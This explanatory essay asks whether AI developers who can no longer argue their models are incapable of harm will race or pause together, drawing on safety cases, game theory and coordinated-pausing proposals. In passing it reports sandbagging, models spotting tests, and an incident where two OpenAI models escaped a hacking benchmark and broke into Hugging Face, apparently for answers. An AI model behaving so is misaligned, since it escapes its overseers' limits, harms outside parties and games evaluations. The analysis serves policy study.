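# When every AI developer loses its inability argument at once: restraint or racing

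## What it means for all developers to lose the inability argument together

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. Before releasing one, a company needs some reason to think it will not help anybody make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. For most of the industry's history, the reason was that the model was not capable enough. That reason weakens as models improve, and because the leading companies have similarly capable models, several can lose it within months of one another. Researchers and executives disagree about whether the companies will then slow down together or speed up.

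### Safety cases and the inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and the car industry, health care and building safety took it up later (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. For an AI model, the claim might be that it cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the evidence might be a set of tests it failed. The harder part is arguing that a model that fails those tests would also fail at the real attack.

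*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) explains the available safety arguments with an analogy. We might believe a diamond is safe from a robber because he is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he is honest (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). An *inability argument* claims that a model, like the infant, lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, even with every safeguard removed.

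*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through the inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a harm could come about, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It then concentrates on the easiest, reasoning that a model too weak for those is too weak for the rest. In the worked example, a person without expertise uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can responsibly test that directly, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises as stand-ins, where the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Trials with people show how a non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice score using only internet search. The developer then tunes the model, gives it tools to bring out whatever ability it has, and tests it. If the model does not lift the non-expert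 to the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that it is too weak to enable the harm.

Each step has a weak point. Testers under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the model does badly. Poor prompting can understate the model's ability, and a sufficiently advanced model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The tests miss new kinds of attack altogether, and for those Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release. Clymer and colleagues also want developers to show a margin of safety by checking that the model fails easier versions of the dangerous task.

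A developer makes the inability argument separately for each danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version that divides the overall claim into several capability red lines, each with its own evidence. A company can therefore lose the argument for cyberattacks and keep it for biological weapons, and two companies lose it "together" only if they lose it for the same danger.

### Why the argument expires

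When Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024, developers relied largely on inability, explicitly or implicitly. It was a good argument at the time. Clymer and colleagues rated it strong on practicality and on the confidence it could give, but weak on how well it would apply to more powerful systems. They reasoned that the same skills make a model useful and dangerous. A model able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet. A model that finds software flaws for the people who fix them can find the same flaws for attackers.

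The argument can also lapse for a model that nobody has retrained. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training rather than specifying them beforehand, and that its risks change with fine-tuning and with the software people build around it. Feakins and colleagues see a deeper problem in how developers make the safety case. They argue that a plane is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. AI developers tend to write the case after the model exists, and it amounts to saying that they looked for problems and found none. Such a company has little other evidence of safety if its test results are no longer reassuring.

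A developer that loses the inability argument can move to a control argument instead of stopping. A control argument grants that the model could do harm and claims that safeguards prevent it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still finds agreement in the field on the sequence of arguments: inability, then control, then alignment, the claim that the model would not misbehave even if it could. But control is harder to argue than inability, because safeguards take time to build and test, and the argument fails if somebody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and runs it without them. So the developer, watching its competitors, has to decide whether to wait for the safeguards or go ahead with weaker ones.

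A developer usually loses the inability argument before anyone has shown that its model is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer can prove a dangerous capability by demonstrating it, but proving its absence requires showing that the testers did not just fail to bring it out. Doubt therefore counts against the developer. Anthropic's policy sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic applies those safeguards to a model that reaches a threshold and also to one that it has not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. In 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter standard for the second reason. The threshold concerned significant help to people with basic scientific training in obtaining or using weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic reported that the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet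 3.7 on some of the tests used as proxies for that ability. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out."

OpenAI went through the same sequence with a model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the level its policy calls Critical. A model at that level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding it. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model was Critical. For the 25 days in between, OpenAI could no longer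 make the inability argument, though it had not yet confirmed the capability.

### What "synchronized" can mean

The phrase "losing the argument at the same time" can refer to three events: rivals' models reach similar capability, rivals' evidence stops supporting the claim of inability, or everyone learns that this has happened. Any of these can occur without the others.

Developers that lose the inability argument together may still differ widely in capability. Similar capability is what people most readily read into the phrase, and it is the least safe thing to assume, because crossing a capability threshold doesn't show how far past it a model has gone. If the threshold is 100 on some scale of hacking skill, models at 101 and 160 have both crossed it. Their developers have both lost the argument, though one of them has an enormous *lead*, meaning the distance in capability between the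 most advanced developer and the next.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two competing firms. The danger in the model depends only on how far the leading firm has gone past the *safety threshold*, the highest capability that current safety work can cover without risk. This threshold rises as safety research advances, unlike a capability threshold, which a company writes into its own policy. The gap between the firms doesn't affect the danger directly, but it changes what each firm wants to do. In the pattern of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader decides when to pause and wait, so both hold back at the same time only when they are level. An argument about two tied companies may therefore not apply to two companies that are both past the safety threshold but far apart.

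Whether a developer can still make the inability argument depends on its tests as much as on its model. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A developer can therefore lose the argument early because its tests are exhausted, or keep it because its tests are careless, even when its model is more dangerous than its rival's.

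In the strict sense, *synchronized loss* means that competing developers become unable, within a short time of each other, to make an inability argument for the same danger. Something like this happened in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

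Developers may all lose the inability argument without knowing that the others have lost it too. A company learns about its own model from internal tests, often months before release, and may say nothing. OpenAI told every competitor about Astra in its August announcement, but learned nothing from it about their unreleased models.

### Five terms from game theory

The disagreement about what happens next depends on a few ideas from game theory, the study of choices whose results are affected by what others choose.

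An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, when everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left risks a collision and gains nothing. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium. When a situation has several equilibria, people may not end up in the best one.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two shops on the same street can face one when deciding whether to open on Sundays. A shop that opens wins customers if its rival closes and keeps its own if its rival opens. So both open, sell no more in seven days than they used to sell in six, and lose their day off.

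In a *stag hunt*, each side does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Two neighbours who plan to carry a piano upstairs face this problem, because each wants to turn up only if the other does.

*Common knowledge* of a fact means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a manager emails two colleagues separately about an office closure, both know about it, but neither can be sure the other does. If she announces it in a meeting, each sees the other hear it.

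A *focal point* is an option that parties choose because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station and have dead phones will probably both try the big clock. The ticket office would be just as good a place to stand, but each friend expects the other to think of the clock.

Common knowledge and focal points help the neighbours with the piano a great deal, because they need only be confident of each other. The shopkeepers get no such help, at least on a single Sunday, because a shopkeeper who is certain that the rival will close has even more reason to open. Whether AI developers would benefit therefore depends largely on which game they are playing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that the level of danger can determine this. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from a better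 model, a firm prefers to keep developing whatever its rival does. This is the shopkeepers' temptation, and it makes a prisoner's dilemma if both firms would still be better off stopping together. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, which is a stag hunt.

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Their answers fit either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both games prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and could sincerely advocate it. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a developer would stay paused if its rivals had already stopped and it could resume without penalty.

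### The two claims

On one view, losing the inability argument at the same time favours restraint, meaning slowing, pausing or limiting development or release for the sake of safety. Every leading developer now has a model it cannot call harmless, and each has reason to fear a disaster whoever causes it. On this view, developers already want to hold back together, and the threshold they have all reached gives them an obvious point at which to do so.

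On the opposing view, losing the argument together favours *racing*, which means developing as fast as possible and cutting back on safety work where the two conflict. Once a rival's model can do the same harm, a company that pauses alone loses its customers without removing the danger. If the rivals are also close in capability, a company may be able to win by sacrificing a little safety, which is the worry behind the race model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

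Both sides can accept everything above about safety cases and still disagree about whom a disaster would harm. Fudenberg and Koh assume in both papers that a disaster ends all firms' profits, which gives even a company that cares only about profit a motive to avoid it. But a terrorist attack that one company's model made possible might mainly harm the public, and perhaps that company's reputation, while its competitors carried on. The benefit of coordination also depends on the size of the danger. In the three-developer model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), if development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a common rule for all developers cuts that to 5.8 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the rule cuts it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 points. The surveys of AI researchers that the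 paper cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, below both starting figures.

They also disagree over what rivals can see. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops openly can expect its rival to follow, but slow or unreliable news of a stop can leave both firms racing until disaster comes. A related dispute is whether the threshold is clear enough to serve as a focal point. "We cannot rule it out" is a company's private judgement about its own tests, under a policy it wrote itself, so rivals may not recognise it as easily as people recognise a station clock as a place to meet.

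The remaining question is whether developers can agree to a joint pause and keep to it. Amodei said he would prefer one but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

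## The case that a shared loss leads to restraint

The argument for restraint starts from how people sometimes coordinate without an agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling described one way this happens, even between enemies, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War held back from using poison gas on each other, which Schelling attributed largely to a tacit understanding. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have left each side to decide how much, where and against whom to suit itself. A general who was willing to hold back if the enemy did therefore had one obvious limit to observe.

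The loss of the inability argument could give AI developers a shared stopping point. Until then, a developer can justify continuing on the grounds that its model can't do the harm, and its rivals would accept that reason. No later point stands out as a place to stop. A company could stop when its model finds 20 percent more software flaws than the last one, but its rivals would have no reason to expect it to stop there rather than at 30 percent. Developers have also written capability thresholds into their own policies, so each has some reason to expect the others to act on reaching one, even if "we cannot rule it out" is a less clear line than a ban on poison gas.

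An obvious stopping place helps only if each side can count on the others having noticed it. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained that this confidence comes from public events. Everyone who sees such an event can tell that the others see it too and will draw the same conclusion from it. The event justifies the endless chain of "I know that you know", so nobody has to reason through it.

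The mathematician Robert Aumann formally defined common knowledge in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He proved that if two people start from the same beliefs, and their current estimates of some probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even when their private evidence differs. Suppose one developer announces a 30 percent chance that models at the current level will enable a major attack, and another announces 5 percent. Each should take the other's figure as a sign of evidence it hasn't seen, and revise its own. Real developers start from different beliefs, so their estimates need not meet, but the theorem gives a reason to think that openness about test results would bring them closer.

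### A stag hunt between two developers

Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that no company wants to slow down first, even if every company agrees that a slowdown would be safer. Whether a public milestone can help depends on the payoffs. Suppose two developers have both lost the inability argument for cyberattacks, and each must either race or pause until its safeguards are ready. The table shows one developer's payoff, in arbitrary units, for each combination of choices.

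| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

A developer that races while its rival pauses wins some customers but creates the danger by itself, so it gets 3 instead of the 4 it would get by pausing too. A developer that pauses while its rival races loses customers and faces the danger anyway, so it gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by racing too. Each does best by matching its rival, so the game is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race.

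The developer doesn't know whether its rival will pause. Let *p* be the chance that it does. Pausing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets *p* at one half, expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing. It races, and the rival races for the same reason, although each would get 4 if both paused.

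A public milestone could raise *p* above that threshold. Suppose each developer has privately lost its inability argument. Each thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival has lost the argument too, and an 80 percent chance that a rival in that position would be willing to pause. A rival that still trusts its argument has no reason to pause, so *p* is at most 64 percent, just under two thirds, and neither pauses. If both then announce that they can no longer rule out the capability, only the doubt about willingness remains, and *p* can be as high as 80 percent. At that value, pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, even though neither company has become more cautious.

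The example works only if both developers have lost the inability argument. If only one has, its announcement gives the other no reason of its own to stop. A pause is also harder to reach with more developers. If a single racer is enough to spoil it, a company that judges four rivals separately must be about 90 percent sure that each will pause to be two-thirds sure that all of them will. A public event also helps with this, because it gives all four the same reason to pause at the same time, so their decisions are no longer independent.

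But it is still an equilibrium for both developers to race after the announcement. If each expects the other to race, both will, no matter how openly they have admitted the danger. Promises don't help much. Aumann pointed out in a 1990 paper that in games with payoffs like these, a promise to cooperate carries no information. A developer that plans to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if it doesn't, so it would promise to pause anyway.

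Pausing is more convincing than promising to pause. If one developer stops in full view, its rival gets 4 for pausing and 3 for racing, so it pauses too. The first developer can foresee this, so it can stop without waiting for a promise. Fudenberg and Koh prove a fuller version of this in *Racing to Ruin*. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium both firms stop by the point where a firm would no longer want to advance even if its rival stood still. Their result assumes that a firm can never restart. A real developer could resume the next week, so its rival may wait to see whether the pause lasts.

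Suppose the 3 becomes a 5, perhaps because most customers would move to whichever company had the better model. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. Even a developer that is certain its rival will pause gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no belief about the rival makes pausing worthwhile. Pausing first is now a mistake too, because the rival would see the pause and race to get 5.

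If racing against a pauser is worth *T*, a developer must be at least 2/(6 − *T*) sure that its rival will pause to justify pausing too. That threshold is two thirds when *T* is 3, 80 percent when it is 3.5, and complete certainty when it is 4. Above 4, no level of confidence is enough. The case for restraint therefore needs the shared loss to keep *T* low as well as to raise *p*. Its supporters can reply that a developer no longer able to call its model harmless must weigh the danger of continuing alone against the customers it would win. Their opponents disagree with them about how much of that danger a company would actually count.

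### Why a tie should help

Developers with equally capable models can pause together without falling behind each other. If two companies' models both score 100 on some scale of hacking skill in March, and both companies stop development until June, each loses three months of progress and some income, but their models are still level.

A pause is harder to arrange between unequal developers than between equal ones. Suppose the leader's capability is 105, the follower's is 80, and the threshold is 100. A rule that stops each company at the threshold stops only the leader and lets the follower cut the gap from 25 points to 5. A rule that freezes both at their current levels leaves the follower 25 points behind, so it has reason to refuse. Either rule puts a greater burden on one company. If both companies are at 100, the two rules have the same effect and burden them equally.

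Equal terms are also easy to settle on. Schelling asked people to divide $100 into two piles, trying to match a partner they couldn't talk to, and nearly all of them split it fifty-fifty. The equivalent for a pause is that every developer at this level stops for the same length of time, and developers with similar capabilities have little reason to argue for anything else.

A tie between the two leaders doesn't include the companies just below them. A third company at 80 gains on both leaders while they wait. They would want it to join them, but like the earlier follower, it has reason to refuse.

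### Coordinated pausing

So far the developers have had to find out about one another's results and work out for themselves what to do next. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a procedure for both. They were writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, when tests for dangerous capabilities were new. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 percent agreed that a company should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett asked what the other companies should do. Their scheme has five steps:

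1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already on the market, and holds back related research from publication.
3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
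4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and builds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety standard, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, companies would stop for a danger that someone else found. That is easier to ask of them after a shared loss, because each then has a model of its own to worry about. But the trigger is a positive finding of danger, which OpenAI did not yet have when it lost the inability argument for Astra. Alaga and Schuett leave the threshold open, so developers could write it to count serious doubt as a failure.

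They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tests | Who holds developers to the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
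| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

In the stag hunt, voluntary pausing gives developers a point at which to stop, but little else. A contract can change the payoffs. A fine worth 2 for racing while the other side pauses lowers the payoff from 5 back to 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. A mutual auditor adds something close to common knowledge, because one organisation tests every developer's models and tells all the developers when a model fails. Alaga and Schuett preferred all the other versions to voluntary pausing. They thought the mutual auditor was the best compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept, and wanted a legal requirement eventually.

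Alaga and Schuett admit that they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, and they raise many of the objections themselves. One is that a pause in the United States would let Chinese companies catch up. Alaga and Schuett replied in 2023 that pauses would be too short for that, that American export controls kept advanced chips from China, and that Chinese companies, wary of their government, had less incentive to build frontier models. This reply looks weaker now, since Amodei described "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" in January 2026, according to a World Economic Forum transcript.

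Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leader might falsely report a dangerous capability to hold its rivals back, and a lagging developer might want to trigger a pause so it can catch up. Alaga and Schuett rely on transparent testing and whistleblowers to expose a leader's false report. Developers at the same level have less to gain from either trick because none has a lead to protect or a gap to close.

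But companies that are tied when a pause begins might not be tied when it ends. Their researchers can keep devising better training methods while large training runs are paused, and two companies would probably not make the same improvements. Capability could then jump when the runs restart. Alaga and Schuett want the restrictions to slow capabilities research itself, but they are less sure that developers should stop all related research, and they concede that some safety techniques also make models more capable.

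Alaga and Schuett argue that a company should stop developing a dangerous model, not just withhold it, because somebody could steal or leak it and the company's own use of it carries risks. An incident in July 2026 gives a stronger reason, since a ban on release would not have prevented it. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, on a hacking benchmark. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently in search of the benchmark's answers (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives OpenAI's account).

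Because auditing is profitable, a mutual auditor would probably face competitors, and developers could then choose a lenient one. Alaga and Schuett allow for several auditors if a failure reported by any of them pauses every developer, but they expect the auditors to struggle to agree on a threshold. If rivals negotiated directly instead, they would risk breaking antitrust law, as lawyers warn in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

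False alarms are harder to deal with. If the industry pauses several times and nothing bad turns up, people will take the next warning less seriously. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous models through. Alaga and Schuett say the threshold should be very high and still let no dangerous models through, but they leave open how to balance the two.

### Who has argued for it

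Two of the people who would have to carry out a pause discussed the idea at Davos in January 2026, on separate occasions that later accounts conflate. Hassabis gave his "I think so" to Emily Chang of Bloomberg. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him as adding that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West is "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards.

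On a panel with Amodei, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination." Amodei expected AI to outdo people at everything within perhaps one or two years, and said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because an agreement with the adversaries would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out."

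The World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript and a second one published by A Letter a Day both attribute a stronger line from the same panel to Hassabis: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." He was replying to the moderator's suggestion that everybody should hope for progress to take longer. Some accounts, including Fudenberg and Koh's and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, attribute the line to Amodei. Going by the transcripts, it was Hassabis who gave the conditional yes to a pause. Amodei wished for more time, and his doubt about enforcement concerned other countries. He apparently saw the rivalry with Hassabis as close to a stag hunt that the two of them could solve if they were the only players.

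Robert Wright, whose newsletter New Savanna was quoting, called Hassabis's answer "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. Hassabis was more specific in July, when he called for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. The frontier companies could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. This is close to the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett described, but with an official body in place of the auditor.

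The broadest statement of this view that month was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July, and The Decoder reported more than 1,200. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao of Meta.

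John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, explained that he signed to help "establish common knowledge" that developers might need ways to coordinate. As Lewis described, signatories can see the names of people at rival companies on the same page and know that those people can see theirs. The statement made it common knowledge that senior people at competing companies want the option of slowing down, but they did not promise to use it. Their personal comments need not represent their companies' views. They were also writing about the speed of automated AI research, a different danger from the cyberattacks and biological weapons for which developers had already lost the inability argument.

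The signatories disagreed about what should follow. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", but the text they signed does not call for a stop or a pause. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved, while Christian Ryan of Anthropic regarded American support as "existential." The Decoder highlighted two comments that were more doubtful. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) surveyed executives in September, after Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace, and found them divided too.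 Several backed a coordinated slowdown, while others bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

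## The case that a shared loss leads to racing

A company whose executives doubt that a joint slowdown will happen can still pause on its own, and it may have good reasons to go first. People who expect racing think these reasons weaken as the company's lead shrinks and mostly disappear when it has no lead.

### The reward for holding back first

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when it loses the inability argument for cyberattacks, and its safeguards will take four months to build. It can hold the model back until they are ready and still launch two months before that rival. Attackers have no comparable model in the meantime, so waiting also delays the danger by four months.

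If a rival has an equally capable model on the same day, the same wait puts the company four months behind and prevents less misuse, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. A three-month lead is an intermediate case, because the company can finish three quarters of the work before the rival catches up. A company with a comfortable lead still gives up four months of sales without competition, but it doesn't risk losing the market.

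A company that holds back alone may also gain more trust from regulators, appeal to banks as a supplier, and attract researchers who worry about safety. Some of these benefits shrink when companies are tied. Customers will probably wait for a cautious leader's model if nothing better is on sale, but they can buy from a tied rival immediately, and some won't come back. Regulators have little reason to trust one company more than the others if four add similar safeguards in the same quarter.

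Reputation could also favor stopping. A company that stopped while its equals carried on would give up more than a comfortable leader would, so people would find its concern easier to believe. Its staff might value that most of all. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, had 1,386 signatories when Fudenberg and Koh cited it in September 2026. But those employees asked for help slowing everyone down, and they might not reward an employer that slowed down alone and lost its position.

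Connor Martin, who works on national security at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the market pulls strongly against restraint even if AI executives sincerely want it. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell in the week after AI companies' leaders called for a slower pace. Analysts at PitchBook, a financial data company, described the safety appeals of OpenAI, Anthropic and others as "tactical market strategies", according to Mint's September 2026 editorial *America versus China*. Executives can resist some of the market pressure, since Sam Altman did say that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

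### Why a rival might press ahead

Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That reluctance fits a stag hunt at least as well, because in a stag hunt the assurance alone would be enough to get both to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh cite Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen for the view that a rival will press ahead. The three hold it for quite different reasons.

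Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published his version on the website of his firm, a16z, in 2023, calling the development and spread of AI a "moral obligation". He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He also denied that AI could want to kill anyone, and thought it no more likely than a toaster to decide to do so. His case for speed rests partly on rejecting one of the dangers that a pause would address, so a developer that takes that danger seriously can't simply adopt his conclusion.

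Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the greatest risks come from a tight race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Each side would abandon caution for fear that the other would get there first. Only a "healthy lead" for the democracies would leave them a margin of error. This applies the reasoning from the example of the company that is six months ahead to countries. He advises protecting the lead so that the democracies can use some of it for safety later.

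Cowen, an economist, is more fatalistic. His column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) appears under a line acknowledging that governments are tempted to put the brakes on AI, followed by "Unfortunately, our enemies won't." When a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered in a later column, "Not much." He expects the logic of the technology to be the main influence on its pace. If he is right, a company that pauses gives up its position and barely affects when dangerous systems arrive.

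Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Cowen worry mainly about rival countries. Their arguments give less support to racing between two American companies, which answer to the same government and often hire each other's staff. Amodei's remark at Davos that he and Hassabis could work things out fits this distinction.

The national lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect is small. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. Mint cites a Mozilla report that puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, 4.4 months behind the top American proprietary ones. According to Mint, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed slowing down just enough to stay ahead of Chinese AI. That rule leaves very little time, since four months of work on safeguards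 would use up most of a 4.4-month gap and exceed a gap of two to three months.

But a rival may not be able to press ahead on its own. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that others quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. *America First*, a newsletter post by mtslive, raises the possibility that if Chinese progress depends on American models, a slower American frontier might slow both countries without a treaty. Two tied companies can't count on that, because each can advance without the other. Copying would still shorten any lead one gained by racing while the other paused. In the stag hunt set out earlier, that lowers the payoff *T* and makes a pause easier to sustain.

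### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows mathematically how a small lead over rivals results in weak precautions. The paper came out long before any company had a frontier model to release.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the losers' precautions make no difference to the risk.

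Suppose one team has a capability of 1.6 and chooses a safety of 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.7. Its rival has a capability of only 1.2 but chooses a safety of 0.4 and scores 0.8. The less capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. Teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. Two companies that could both stay in business after one of them won would have an *e* between 0 and 1.

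Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. If µ is 10, the best team is usually so far ahead that its rivals can't beat it by skimping on safety. If µ is 0.1, any team can win by skimping slightly more than the others.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the equilibrium for different states of knowledge. With no information, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows everyone's. In the table, *k* stands for (*n* − 1)*e* + 1, *D* is the gap in capability between the best team and the runner-up, and safety is at most 1.

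| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*ne*) | 1 − µ/(*ne*) if µ is below *ne*; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | *c*/*k* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if µ is below *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | *D*/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ is below *e*; otherwise the same plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

For two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 2, the chances of disaster are 0, 33 and 42 percent.

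With no information, both teams choose full safety. Each then wins half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. Cutting safety to 0.9 would lower a team's expected value to 0.494, because its chance of winning would rise to about 55 percent but its AI would succeed only 90 percent of the time.

With private information, each team sets its safety at half its capability. Suppose the rival does this, so its score is also half its capability. A team that scores *c* − *s* then beats any rival whose capability is below 2(*c* − *s*). Capabilities run from 0 to 2, so the chance of that is *c* − *s*. A loser gets nothing at this level of enmity, so the team's expected payoff is *s*(*c* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is half of *c*. The better of two randomly chosen teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

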